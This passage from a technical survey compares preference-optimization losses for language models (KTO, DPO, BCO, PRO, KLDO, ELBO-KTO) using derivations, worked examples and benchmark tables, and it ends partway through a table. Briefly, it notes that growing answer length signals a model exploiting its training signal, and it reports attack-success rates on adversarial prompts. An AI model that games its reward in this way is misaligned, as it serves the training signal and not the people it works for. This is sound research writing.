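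Single labels don't come in pairs, so there is no midpoint to take within each pair. BCO instead uses one δ for the whole dataset, halfway between the average u of the desired responses and the average u of the undesired ones, and updates it as a moving average during training. Unlike KTO's reference point, δ is computed from the labelled responses themselves and can be negative. But like KTO's reference point, it is shared across prompts, so it doesn't correct for differences in log Z(x).

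### Good and bad labels from different prompts

Going from pairs to separate averages implicitly requires the good and bad responses to answer the same mix of prompts. User feedback rarely meets this condition. If a model writes well but codes badly, most of the thumbs-up will be on writing prompts and most of the thumbs-down on coding prompts. A classifier could then separate good from bad responses partly by topic.

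BCO corrects for this by weighting each undesired response by how much more common its prompt is in the good data than in the bad data. With the shift included, the full loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BCO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{desired}}\bigl[\log\sigma(u-\delta)\bigr] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{undesired}}\left[\frac{p(\text{good}\mid x)}{p(\text{bad}\mid x)}\,\log\sigma(\delta-u)\right]$$

A separate small classifier estimates the two probabilities in the fraction from the prompt alone. Jung and colleagues built it from a frozen text-embedding model with 137 million parameters and eight logistic regressions. The correction assumes that the two datasets differ only in their prompts, so a given prompt would have the same good and bad responses in either one. It also assumes equal numbers of good and bad labels; otherwise the weights are off by a constant factor.

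If the prompt classifier gives a coding prompt a 20% chance of coming from the good data, an undesired answer to it has a weight of 0.25. An undesired answer to a writing prompt with an 80% chance has a weight of 4. This restores the balance between topics, but it gives the least weight to each example of the failures users complain about most often. Jung and colleagues tried the reverse correction, which gives more weight to the rare good answers on coding prompts. It did best on data from Llama-2-7b-chat but worse than no weighting on data from gpt-3.5-turbo.

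To simulate user feedback, they labelled gpt-3.5-turbo's answers in UltraFeedback good if their helpfulness score was 5 and bad if it was lower. They then trained the 1.6-billion-parameter StableLM-2 and had GPT-4 compare its answers with gpt-3.5-turbo's.

| Loss | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Classification only | 12.2% |
| With reward shift | 13.8% |
| With prompt weights | 14.8% |
| With both (BCO) | 16.2% |

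The gains are small, and the paper reports one ablation inconsistently. Replacing the eight regressions with one lowers the win rate from 16.2% to 14.6% in the table, but from 25.1% to 21.6% in the text. In a more direct test, most of the desired responses came from one collection of prompts, ShareGPT, and most of the undesired responses came from another, FLAN. When only a quarter of the data had prompts with both labels, KTO and the unweighted classifier fell below the starting model on FLAN prompts, while BCO stayed above it.

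Apart from the prompt weights, BCO is close to the concave variant of KTO, which also uses −log σ. Both give the most weight to badly misplaced responses, so they lack KTO's protection against wrong labels. The concave variant did much worse than KTO in the ablations by Ethayarajh and colleagues. However, it kept KTO's reference point, so those results do not show how BCO, which combines −log σ with a different reference point, would have done on the same data.

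### Splitting the DPO loss in two

BCO bounds the DPO loss. PRO, which Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, introduced, rewrites it exactly. For one preference pair with gap d = u_D − u_U, the rewriting is

$$-\log\sigma(d) = -\tfrac{1}{2}d \;+\; \mathrm{KL}\bigl(\tfrac12 \,\|\, \sigma(d)\bigr) + \log 2$$

The first term rewards a wider gap d at a constant rate. The second, the KL term, compares a fair coin with a coin that lands heads with probability σ(d). It penalises a gap equally in either direction, so swapping the labels would not change it. Its slope approaches one half as d grows and eventually cancels the slope of the first term, which is why DPO's gradient fades once a pair has a wide margin.

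Guo and colleagues prove the general version for a single prompt, with responses drawn from some distribution μ. The DPO loss over all possible pairs has the same gradient as

$$\underbrace{-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\bigl[s(y)\log\pi_\theta(y)\bigr]}_{\text{optimizer}} \;+\; \underbrace{\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y_1,y_2\sim\mu}\Bigl[\mathrm{KL}\bigl(\tfrac12\,\|\,\sigma(u_1-u_2)\bigr)\Bigr]}_{\text{regularizer}}$$

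The score s(y) is the probability that people prefer y to another response drawn from μ, minus one half. A response that wins 80% of its comparisons has a score of 0.3. Comparisons therefore contribute only this score for each response, and a developer can estimate it from other kinds of feedback.

For binary feedback, the estimated score is the label minus the average label. If good responses are labeled +½ and bad ones −½, a set of 80 good and 20 bad responses has an average label of 0.3. Each good response then scores +0.2 and each bad one −0.8, so the two groups have equal total weight. In KTO, the developer has to create this balance by choosing λ_D and λ_U.

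However, the derivation does not fully cover unpaired data. It treats each prompt separately, so if a prompt has only one labelled response, that response's label equals the average and its score is zero. A nonzero score requires several labelled responses to the prompt or an average over many prompts.

### Likelihood underdetermination and the hyper response

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between two implied rewards, so it doesn't determine the probabilities themselves. Guo and colleagues call this likelihood underdetermination. In the example of "The sky is", training gave "blue." a probability of 0.60 and "green." 0.05. If both probabilities were a hundred times smaller, the DPO loss would still be 0.64, but the model would give some other answer more than 99% of the time.

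The decomposition traces the cause to the regularizer. In the full loss, the regularizer compares every possible response with every other, and it reaches zero only when the policy equals the reference model. In practice, DPO computes it from the labelled pairs alone, so nothing constrains the probabilities of those responses relative to all the others. Because the regularizer does not depend on labels, it can also include unlabelled responses.

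Guo and colleagues show that when the regularizer covers all responses, the optimum, if one exists, multiplies the probability of every unseen response by the same factor C. It multiplies the probability of responses with positive scores by more than C, and of those with negative scores by less. These factors must average to 1 under the reference model because probabilities sum to one, so at least one desired response must end up more probable than it was at the start, which DPO does not guarantee.

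There are too many possible responses to enumerate, so PRO combines the unseen ones into a single "hyper response". Its probability is one minus the total probability of the labelled responses, which requires no extra sampling. In the sky example, the hyper response has a probability of 0.50 under the reference model and 0.35 under the trained policy. Its implied reward is therefore −0.36 nats, which is 0.76 nats lower than that of "blue." If the trained policy made "blue." and "green." both a hundred times less probable, the hyper response would have a probability of 0.99, and its implied reward would be 4.9 nats higher than that of "blue." With β = 0.1, the penalty for this gap would be about 40 times larger than for the original one.

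The method controls only the total probability of the unseen responses, not how it is divided among them. Guo and colleagues argue that this matters little because most of these responses start out extremely improbable. When answers are long, the labelled responses have almost no probability under either model, so by this formula the hyper response has a probability close to 1 under both and an implied reward close to zero. It then acts much like a fixed reference point of zero.

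PRO multiplies the regularizer by a constant α. A larger α keeps the policy closer to the reference model. Suppose a prompt has one good and one bad response, and the regularizer samples each of them a quarter of the time and the hyper response half of the time. With β = 0.1 and α = 4, the optimum puts the good response about 13 nats above the unseen responses and the bad one about 13 nats below them. With α = 8, both distances are about 5 nats. If α is too small (below about 2.7 in this example), there is no optimum.

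PRO differs from KTO mainly in having this finite target. PRO pushes a response back after it passes the target. It also keeps pushing strongly on desired responses far below the baseline, and the total weight on any response stays bounded.

In the experiments by Guo and colleagues, the binary version generally matched or outperformed KTO and DPO. KTO scores each response separately, so its loss does not have DPO's form of underdetermination. Yet training Pythia-6.9B with KTO on a set of human preferences still roughly doubled the average response length and lowered the win rate. Growing length is a common sign that a model is exploiting its training signal, so underdetermination cannot be the only cause of such exploitation.

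### Losses as estimates of distance

A classifier can reach a low loss only if the two classes differ, so its lowest achievable loss measures how different they are. *LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise* (Haldar, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to alignment, where the two classes are prompts with good responses, drawn from a distribution D⁺, and prompts with bad responses, drawn from D⁻.

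For KTO with both weights equal to 1, the sum of the average losses on good and bad responses is

$$1 - \Bigl(\mathbb{E}_{D^+}\bigl[\sigma(u-\beta z_0)\bigr] - \mathbb{E}_{D^-}\bigl[\sigma(u-\beta z_0)\bigr]\Bigr)$$

The loss is lowest when σ is 1 on every response that is more common among good responses than bad ones, and 0 on all others. The difference in brackets then equals the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same set of responses. KTO's lowest loss is therefore 1 minus this distance. Without prompt weights, BCO's lowest loss is log 4 minus twice the Jensen-Shannon divergence. This divergence is the average of the KL divergences of D⁺ and D⁻ from an equal mixture of the two.

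Suppose 80% of good responses and 30% of bad ones explain their reasoning, and this is the only difference between them. The total variation distance between good and bad responses is then 0.5, and the Jensen-Shannon divergence is about 0.13. The lowest possible losses are 0.5 for KTO and 1.12 for BCO. Haldar and colleagues find no known distance that corresponds to DPO's loss and give only a bound that involves total variation.

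The two distances lead to different final policies. Let R be a response's frequency among good responses divided by its frequency among bad ones. BCO's optimum multiplies the reference probability by R^(1/β), up to normalisation. KTO's optimum depends only on whether R is above 1, so it treats a response with a slight majority of good labels the same as one whose labels are all good.

In the earlier example of a 60–40 disagreement, DPO's optimum raised the majority's choice from about 1% to 37%. If each comparison is split into one good and one bad label, R is 1.5 for the majority's choice and 1/1.5 for the other. With β = 0.1, BCO multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by 2.25¹⁰, or about 3,300, which raises the majority's choice to 97%. KTO raises it to 100% in the limit.

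These results depend on several assumptions, most of which Haldar and colleagues leave implicit:

- The baselines z₀ and δ stay constant, although both change during real training.
- Good and bad responses answer the same mix of prompts.
- The policy can give any response any implied reward.

The last assumption cannot hold exactly. If a response has a reference probability of 0.4, its log probability can rise by at most log(1/0.4) = 0.92 nats. With β = 0.1 and a reference point of zero, σ then cannot exceed 0.52, far from the value of 1 that the KTO result requires. Long responses start with very small probabilities and have much more room to rise, but KTO's loss still reaches the stated minimum only in the limit of infinite implied rewards.

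Haldar and colleagues used the theory to construct a new loss, KLDO, which estimates the KL divergence between D⁺ and D⁻:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KLDO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{D^+}[u] + \log \mathbb{E}_{D^-}\bigl[e^{u}\bigr]$$

Every desired response has the same weight in the objective's gradient. Among undesired responses, the weight grows exponentially with u, so the largest contributions by far come from those whose probability under the policy is highest relative to the reference model.

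They expected BCO and KLDO to separate harmful from harmless prompts more clearly than KTO, because KTO is based on total variation, which responds less to differences between distributions that are already far apart. They trained five models of 1 to 7 billion parameters and measured how far apart the two kinds of prompt were in each model's internal representations. BCO produced a larger distance than KTO on four of the five. Models trained with BCO also complied with fewer adversarial prompts on all five, with the largest difference on Mistral-7B (3.1% compared with 40.4%). The training set had only 1,256 prompts, and the learning rate was 5 × 10⁻⁵, fifty times the maximum Hugging Face recommends for KTO at β = 0.1. The models were trained with LoRA, which updates a small set of added parameters and usually works with higher learning rates, but the results may still reflect KTO's settings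 as much as its use of total variation.

The choice of undesired responses also mattered. For harmless prompts, one dataset used acceptable but weaker answers as the undesired responses, and the other used refusals. With refusals, the share of successful attacks on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model fell from 32.1% to 13.3% under KTO and from 9.8% to 4.6% under BCO.

### From two labels to a ranking

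Haldar, Xing and Song (2026), in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, extend the divergence view to rankings of several responses. A response in the middle of a ranking is better than some and worse than others, so it contributes to both D⁺ and D⁻. The method first draws a rank for the desired response, with higher ranks more likely, and then draws a lower rank for the undesired response, favouring ranks further down. For five responses, the paper's weights produce these shares:

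| Rank | Share of D⁺ | Share of D⁻ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 0% |
| 2 | 30% | 4% |
| 3 | 20% | 13% |
| 4 | 10% | 29% |
| 5 | 0% | 54% |

When there are two responses, the first is always desired and the second always undesired, so the loss reduces to the binary loss. The version based on total variation resembles KTO with a reference point of zero. Under similar idealised assumptions, the optimal implied rewards never reverse the true ranking, though they can be tied. The policy's probabilities follow the ranking only if β is small enough for the rewards to outweigh differences in the reference model's probabilities.

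In experiments on models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, the versions based on total variation and reverse KL divergence did best and beat two earlier methods for ranked data. The researchers used a reward model to produce the rankings and kept only those with clear differences in score, so the results are weak evidence of how the methods would perform on noisy human rankings. The results also weaken the 2025 paper's explanation for KTO's poorer results, because total variation should not have been among the best choices here if it were too insensitive to train on.

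### KTO for diffusion language models

All the losses so far require the log-probability of a response, which is impractical to compute exactly for a diffusion language model. Such a model starts from a masked or otherwise corrupted response and refines many tokens in parallel over repeated steps, rather than generating them from left to right, so the probability of the finished text is not a simple product of token probabilities.

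Jindal, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization*, replace the log-probability with an estimate of its evidence lower bound (ELBO). They mask a random share of the response's tokens, measure how well the model predicts them, and average over several random draws. The estimated implied reward, $\hat r$, is the policy's ELBO minus the reference model's. This difference may not be a lower bound on the true implied reward, because the two ELBOs may fall below their log-probabilities by different amounts.

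Random masking also makes the estimates noisy. Jindal and colleagues use the same masks for the policy and the reference model, so that much of the noise cancels, and spread their samples over many masking levels. They prove an upper bound on both the bias and the variance of the loss in terms of the remaining noise.

KTO's usual reference point would require still more ELBO estimates for the mismatched responses. The new method, ELBO-KTO, uses the batch average of the estimated implied rewards, $\hat b$, instead:

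$$\ell(x,y) = \lambda_y\Bigl[1-\sigma\bigl(\pm\beta(\hat r(x,y) - \hat b)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

The sign is plus for a desired response and minus for an undesired one. This baseline needs no extra computation, but it depends on the mix of labels. If nine desired responses average 5 nats and one undesired response is at −5 nats, the batch average is 4 nats, whereas BCO's midpoint is zero.

| Objective | Data needed | Baseline | Influence of extreme examples |
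|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Preference pairs | The other response in the pair | Near its maximum if badly misranked; fades once the margin is wide |
| KTO | Single labels | Average for mismatched responses, at least zero | Fades in both directions |
| BCO | Single labels and a prompt classifier | Midpoint of the good and bad averages | Near its maximum on the wrong side; fades on the right side |
| PRO, binary form | Single labels | Hyper response and other labelled responses | Strong but bounded on the wrong side; reverses past a target on the right side |
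| KLDO | Single labels | Log of the average e^u of undesired responses | Constant for desired responses; grows exponentially with u for undesired ones |
| Ranked total variation | Ranked responses | Zero | Fades in both directions |
| ELBO-KTO | Single labels | Batch average | Fades in both directions |

Jindal and colleagues applied ELBO-KTO to LLaDA-8B-Instruct, a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters. An automatic judge compared each trained model with the original. The adjusted win rate was 65.9% after training on a mixed dataset of 14,000 labelled examples and 62.3% after training on a binary version of UltraFeedback. The UltraFeedback model also matched or exceeded the original on tests of mathematics and general knowledge. In each update, the policy and the reference model process one response per example, rather than the two in a preference pair. This saving matters more here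 because every ELBO estimate takes several passes through the model.

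## How the methods compare on the same data

KTO and DPO perform about equally well when trained on the same balanced data, and which does better depends on the test and the training settings. In the original experiments by Ethayarajh and colleagues, KTO matched or beat DPO. In a later comparison by Guo and colleagues, DPO did better on some tests and KTO on others, while PRO did slightly better than both. Both groups gave KTO the same pairs as DPO, split into single labelled responses.

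### The original KTO experiments

These results are from 2024, and the models are now old. Ethayarajh and colleagues first compared KTO with DPO on the Pythia (1.4 to 12 billion parameters) and Llama (7 to 30 billion) models from their test of human-aware losses. They trained the models on a mixture of three human-feedback datasets, and GPT-4 again judged the answers on helpfulness, harmlessness and conciseness.

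After supervised finetuning, KTO and DPO had similar win rates at every model size. Without it, KTO beat DPO on all three Llama models, and the difference was statistically significant at 7 and 30 billion parameters (p < 0.01 after correction for multiple comparisons). The Pythia models showed no significant difference. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that the advantage requires a minimum model capacity. However, parameter count alone cannot be the threshold, because the largest Pythia model is bigger than the smallest Llama model.

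Without prior supervised finetuning, models trained with DPO gave much longer answers, rambled, and invented whole conversations with the user, while KTO kept the average length roughly constant. But the standard DPO procedure begins with supervised finetuning, so KTO's clearest advantage is in a setup that DPO users normally avoid. In practice, KTO may let a developer skip finetuning. On the 13- and 30-billion-parameter Llama models, KTO alone was competitive with finetuning followed by KTO. On the newer Llama-3 8B, skipping finetuning raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 10.6% to 11.3% but lowered the GSM8K score from 60.2% to 57.9%.

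The largest reported gap comes from the same setup as the ablations, with the finetuned Mistral model Zephyr-SFT and UltraFeedback:

| Test | Starting model | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 39.0 | 40.0 | 53.5 |
| BBH (difficult reasoning) | 46.3 | 44.1 | 52.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (general instructions) | 6.4 | 7.8 | 12.5 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 57.2 | 58.2 | 58.6 |
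| HumanEval (programming) | 30.1 | 30.1 | 30.9 |
| TyDi QA (multilingual questions) | 36.3 | 36.5 | 31.2 |

The paper gives no error bars for these scores. If the GSM8K test had 200 questions, as the scores suggest, the 13.5-point difference would be about 2.7 standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation. A weak DPO baseline is more likely, since DPO raised the starting model's average over the six tests only from 35.9 to 36.1.

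KTO may also have taken more training steps than DPO. Ethayarajh and colleagues used a batch size of 32 throughout. If a DPO batch contained 32 pairs and a KTO batch 32 single responses, KTO made twice as many updates in one pass through the data. This cannot explain the whole gap, because KTO still scored 50.0 on GSM8K when it trained on only one response from each pair.

The only comparison with human judges used Mistral-7B models trained on OpenAssistant, a dataset of conversations written by volunteers. Workers at an annotation service made 214 comparisons for each method, choosing between the model's answer and the desired response in the dataset. They skipped questions that needed special expertise, such as coding.

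| Judge | DPO win rate | KTO win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Human workers | 62.1% ± 5.7 | 72.9% ± 5.3 |
| GPT-4 | 60.0% ± 3.7 | 65.2% ± 3.6 |

The ranges are 90% confidence intervals. The difference is significant with human judges (p < 0.05) but not with GPT-4. The human judges agreed with GPT-4 in 68.7% of cases for KTO and 65.9% for DPO, so GPT-4 is only a rough guide to what people prefer. The comparison is good evidence for KTO, although it covers one model, one dataset and one training run per method.

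### A second comparison on Mistral-7B

Guo and colleagues also trained a finetuned Mistral-7B model for one pass over UltraFeedback. They tried several values of β for each method and reported the best result. Besides DPO and KTO, they tested Noise Contrastive Alignment (NCA), which treats learning from numerical ratings as a classification problem. They also tested two versions of their own method, PRO, one for preference pairs and one for binary feedback.

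| Test | Start | DPO | KTO | NCA | PRO, pairs | PRO, binary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, raw win rate | 4.3 | 19.8 | 14.6 | 13.4 | 19.6 | 21.5 |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 8.7 | 18.4 | 17.4 | 17.2 | 20.2 | 20.5 |
| MT-Bench (conversation, out of 10) | 4.87 | 5.52 | 5.98 | 6.03 | 6.06 | 6.06 |
| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 2.4 | 19.2 | 25.7 | 26.4 | 29.0 | 30.1 |
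| ARC (science questions) | 51.5 | 61.8 | 55.4 | 58.6 | 61.3 | 59.8 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 42.2 | 43.5 | 41.0 | 42.4 | 43.8 | 42.7 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 29.0 | 32.0 | 33.0 | 32.1 | 32.6 | 32.8 |
| Average rank | 6.0 | 3.3 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.7 |

DPO beat KTO on AlpacaEval 2, ARC and TruthfulQA, while KTO beat DPO on MT-Bench, IFEval and GPQA. The binary version of PRO had the best average rank, ahead of the version that uses pairs, so discarding the pairing did not measurably hurt PRO on this data. But Guo and colleagues developed PRO themselves, the table has no error bars, and many of the differences are small. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts, which gives each raw win rate a standard error of more than one point.

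All the trained models scored below 1.4% on another mathematics benchmark in the same study. That benchmark was too hard to separate the models, so it does not help to check KTO's large gain on GSM8K.

The two studies used similar starting models, the same source of training data and the same optimizer. KTO's raw AlpacaEval 2 win rate was similar in both, at 12.5% in the first and 14.6% in the second, but DPO's was 7.8% in the first and 19.8% in the second. The ranking therefore changed mainly because DPO did far better in the second study. The choice of β is a plausible reason, since Ethayarajh and colleagues generally used β = 0.1 for DPO, while Guo and colleagues chose the best value from a range. The studies also ran the evaluation differently, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of β.

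### Learning rate and other settings

Ethayarajh and colleagues found that performance depends more on the learning rate than on any other setting. The best rate for KTO is usually 2 to 10 times the best rate for DPO. For models of about 8 billion parameters, they recommend starting at 5 × 10⁻⁶ with KTO, compared with a default of 5 × 10⁻⁷ for DPO. Comparing the methods at the same learning rate can therefore disadvantage one of them. If the rate is too high, the implied rewards of desired and undesired responses both fall.

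Guo and colleagues trained every method at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, a tenth of the rate recommended for KTO, so their table may understate KTO's performance. But Ethayarajh and colleagues also used DPO's default rate in most of their comparisons, including those in which KTO won, so the learning rate cannot explain why the two studies disagree. Hugging Face recommends a maximum well below 5 × 10⁻⁶ for KTO at the usual β, so how much the lower rate hurts KTO is also uncertain.

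KTO's settings can affect its scores as much as the choice between KTO and DPO. On Zephyr-SFT, halving the weight on desired responses, λ_D, lowered the BBH score from 52.6 to 30.5, well below DPO's 44.1. Doubling λ_D lowered the GSM8K score from 53.5 to 43.0, and raising β to 0.5 lowered it to 45.0. KTO scored higher than DPO on GSM8K at every reported value of β and λ_D, but not on BBH. The paper doesn't report DPO's scores on these tests across a similar range of settings.

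### Growing responses and what judges reward

Alignment training often makes answers longer, which some judges reward and others don't. The length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score estimates what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's. In the table from Guo and colleagues, DPO leads KTO by 5.2 points on the raw score but by only 1.0 point on the length-controlled score. Most of DPO's lead on that benchmark therefore appears to come from length.

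The ranking can reverse when the judge is asked to consider conciseness. Guo and colleagues trained Pythia-6.9B on Anthropic-HH, a dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, and asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 which answers were more helpful, harmless and concise. After a sweep over β, KTO and NCA clearly beat DPO, whose answers were longer, and PRO also did well.

KTO does not always keep answer length stable. In a run with β = 0.1, the average response length rose from 113.6 at the first evaluation to 235.6 at the end of training, and the win rate fell by 6.64%. DPO's answers also became much longer and its win rate dropped substantially, while both versions of PRO stayed close to their starting values. Ethayarajh and colleagues had found that KTO kept length roughly constant on Llama models.

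Guo and colleagues suggest that the decline comes from KTO's S-shaped curve. Updates on earlier examples can lower the probability of desired responses that appear later in the dataset. By the time training reaches such a response, its implied reward may be so far below the reference point that KTO gives it almost no weight. NCA and PRO use a logarithmic loss, which keeps raising the probability of desired responses even when their implied reward is this low.

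This mechanism could explain why KTO fails to recover desired responses, but it does not explain why the answers become longer. Guo and colleagues did not test it by changing the curve in this run. Their best β for KTO on this dataset was 0.03, which gives the mechanism some indirect support because a lower β lets distant responses keep more weight. But the concave variant of KTO, which keeps pushing on distant responses, did much worse than standard KTO on Zephyr-SFT. Those tests measured accuracy and win rates, not length, so they do not settle the question.

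### Testing the advice about noisy labels

Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend KTO when feedback is already binary, especially if one label is much more common. For preference pairs, they base their advice on a prediction that KTO will do better with noisy labels and DPO with clean ones. However, in results from Guo and colleagues, each method did better on some tests after training on UltraFeedback, so the amount of noise in a dataset cannot by itself determine which method ranks higher.

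A more direct test would add known errors to the labels. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, did this for preference pairs. They did not test KTO, but one of their losses applies the same S-shaped curve to the gap between the two responses in a pair. Let z be β times the implied reward of the desired response minus that of the undesired one. DPO minimises −log σ(z), and the alternative minimises

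$$\ell(z) = 1 - \sigma(z)$$

The alternative loss is symmetric, meaning that ℓ(z) and ℓ(−z) always add up to the same number, here 1. If a share ε of the labels is flipped at random, the average loss for a pair becomes

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(z) + \varepsilon\,\ell(-z) = (1-2\varepsilon)\,\ell(z) + \varepsilon$$

With 30% of labels flipped, the expected loss is 0.4 ℓ(z) + 0.3. The errors weaken the training signal, but the loss still falls whenever the gap widens in the right direction. With the same errors, however, DPO's loss is lowest when σ(z) = 0.7, or z ≈ 0.85, and beyond that point DPO narrows the gap. KTO's loss on a single response has the same symmetry as ℓ when λ_D equals λ_U and the reference point stays fixed.

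Nishimori and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama-3.2 model on 20,000 pairs from each of two datasets. They randomly flipped up to 40% of the labels. GPT-4o-mini compared the helpfulness of the model's answers with that of reference answers, and the table gives the win rates in percent.

| Dataset and loss | No added errors | 20% flipped | 30% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
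| Anthropic-HH, DPO | 84.5 | 81.8 | 81.5 | 79.6 |
| Anthropic-HH, S-shaped | 85.8 | 84.4 | 83.9 | 82.1 |
| UltraFeedback, DPO | 60.3 | 58.3 | 57.0 | 55.5 |
| UltraFeedback, S-shaped | 63.3 | 63.5 | 62.8 | 60.7 |

When errors were added to the labels, the advantage of the S-shaped loss grew from 1.3 to 2.5 points on Anthropic-HH and from 3.0 to 5.2 points on UltraFeedback. This supports the prediction that an S-shaped curve helps more when labels are noisier. The results don't support the advice that DPO is better on clean data, because DPO did worse even without added errors. However, the original labels also contain errors, so neither dataset shows how the methods compare on clean data.

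Each win rate is an average over ten random seeds for generating answers. The seeds show how much scores vary between samples from a trained model, but not how much they would vary between training runs. Real labeling mistakes are also less random than these flips, since people are more likely to mislabel a pair when the two responses are similar.

### Fresh responses and a moving reference model

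The experiments so far used fixed, off-policy data. In *Humanline*, Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) tested whether the choice of loss matters less than where the responses come from. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO, KTO and Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method that compares several responses to the same prompt. The offline version of each method used responses from other models. The online version used the same prompts, but the policy generated new responses during training and a reward model scored them.

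On AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, the online versions had win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times those of the offline versions trained on the same number of examples. In the Mistral-7B table, DPO's win rate was 1.36 times KTO's before length control and 1.06 times afterwards. The two comparisons use different models and judges, but training on fresh responses seems to matter at least as much as the choice between DPO and KTO.

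Liu and colleagues explain the gap with prospect theory's weighting function, which KTO leaves out. They argue that each response should appear in training as often as people think the model produces it. On-policy responses come closer to those frequencies than responses from a much better or worse model do.

They then tried to get the same benefit from fixed data by making two changes to each loss:

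- **Syncing:** every few steps, the current policy's weights replace those of the reference model just before the policy updates. The implied reward then measures recent change, not the total change since training began.
- **Clipping:** before computing the loss, the method limits the ratio of the policy's probability for each token to the reference model's. The best range for following instructions was 0.22 to 4.48.

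With these changes, training on the fixed data matched online training for all three losses, and for GRPO it was also more than six times faster. Performance was worse when the reference model copied the policy after an update, which made the two identical at the next step and every implied reward zero.

The results support the method more strongly than the psychological explanation. Most of the improvement came from syncing, and without it the models did no better than ordinary offline ones. Clipping, the part that Liu and colleagues derive from distorted probabilities, closed the rest of the gap. Their derivation also assumes that people misjudge the probability of text in the same way they misjudge the probability of winning money, which nobody has tested for such large sets of outcomes.

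Syncing the reference model with the policy at every step removes much of KTO's protection against wrong labels. Implied rewards return to near zero each time, so almost every response keeps nearly its maximum weight. The training labels in this experiment came from a reward model, so the results do not show how the change would work with noisy labels from users.

Liu and colleagues divided the fixed data into quarters by how probable the responses were under the starting model. Training on the least probable quarter gave significantly worse results than training on the others. Feedback on answers from a very different model may therefore remain less useful, even with syncing and clipping.

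### Use in published training recipes

DPO's use in published training recipes is well documented. Guo and colleagues cite Llama 3, Qwen2, Mixtral, Tülu 2 and Zephyr, all from 2023 or 2024, as examples. None of the studies compared in this section mentions a commercial model trained with KTO, BCO or PRO, but this is weak evidence about actual use because developers don't have to disclose how they train on private user feedback.

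Good/bad labels are nevertheless common in training for mathematical reasoning, where a program can check the final answer and give each response a binary label without a human rater. According to Liu and colleagues, the standard approach in 2025 was online training with a reward for a correct final answer, and they cite the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 as an example.

GRPO turns these labels into training weights by comparing each response with others to the same prompt. It subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a model answers a problem eight times and gets two right, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer gets a weight of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all eight answers are correct or all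 are wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the labels.

This gives each prompt its own baseline, whereas KTO uses a shared reference point. But it requires several labelled responses to every prompt, and a user who clicks thumbs down on an answer labels only one. The widespread use of correctness rewards is therefore little evidence of how well KTO works on ordinary user feedback.

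## What it means to say that undesired responses are harder to unlearn

Splitting a preference pair into two labels yields one desired and one undesired response, so most of the comparisons so far used balanced data, but feedback from users is seldom balanced. To test extreme imbalance, Guo and colleagues discarded 99% of one kind of response and kept all of the other. Training failed badly when few desired responses were left, but went reasonably well when few undesired ones were. They took this as a sign that undesired responses are harder to unlearn than desired ones are to learn.

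This supposed asymmetry between the labels can mean four different things:

- The loss gives the two labels different weights. This depends on settings such as KTO's λ_D and λ_U, which a developer can change.
- Training on undesired responses is less stable, so settings that work on mostly desired data make the policy collapse on mostly undesired data.
- Training on undesired responses ends in a worse model, even when each kind of data has its own best settings and nothing collapses.
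- One undesired label carries less information. A bad label on "green." leaves open what the right answer to "The sky is" would be, while a good label on "blue." supplies one.

Each of these claims can be true without the others, and each needs a different test. Training on both kinds of data with identical settings can reveal a difference in stability. To find out which data produce the better model, a researcher has to tune each run separately and compare the best results. Information per label is harder still to measure, because it depends on what the model has already learned.

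### Two meanings of "unlearning"

Unlearning a response means lowering the probability that the policy gives to it and to similar responses. Many researchers instead use "unlearning" to mean removing the influence of particular training examples, so that a model behaves as if it had never been trained on them. A developer might want this when a training text turns out to be private.

Unlearning a response and removing the influence of a label can have opposite effects. Suppose a thumbs-down on the response "green." has lowered its probability from 0.10 to 0.05, so the policy has partly unlearned it. If the developer later removes the influence of that thumbs-down, the probability should go back up to about 0.10.

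A method in *Explainable reinforcement learning from human feedback to improve alignment* (2025) uses the second operation to achieve the aim of the first. It starts with an RLHF model that answers some prompts badly. The method reduces the influence of selected training examples on the reward model, then finetunes the policy with the revised reward model. A KL constraint keeps the policy close to the original on prompts that it already answered well. The selected examples are a small part of the training data, so this takes less computation than repeating RLHF from the start.

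Guo and colleagues' claim is about response probabilities. Removing all trace of a training example from a model is a separate problem, and difficulty in doing so is not evidence for their claim.

### Weights that the developer chooses

KTO weights the two labels equally by default, and the recommended settings slightly favour desired responses. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest giving desired responses between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of undesired ones, a somewhat wider range than Hugging Face recommends.

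They found this range by experiment. Their tentative explanation is that most benchmarks reward good answers more than they punish bad ones. On a toxicity test, where one terrible answer matters more than several excellent ones, the better ratio might be below 1. The preference for desired responses may therefore come from the benchmarks rather than from any difficulty in learning from undesired ones.

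The effect of the weights also varies a good deal between tests. Ethayarajh and colleagues varied λ_D for Zephyr-SFT on UltraFeedback, which had equal numbers of both labels, and kept λ_U at 1:

| λ_D | GSM8K (mathematics) | BBH (reasoning) | MMLU (knowledge) | HumanEval (programming) |
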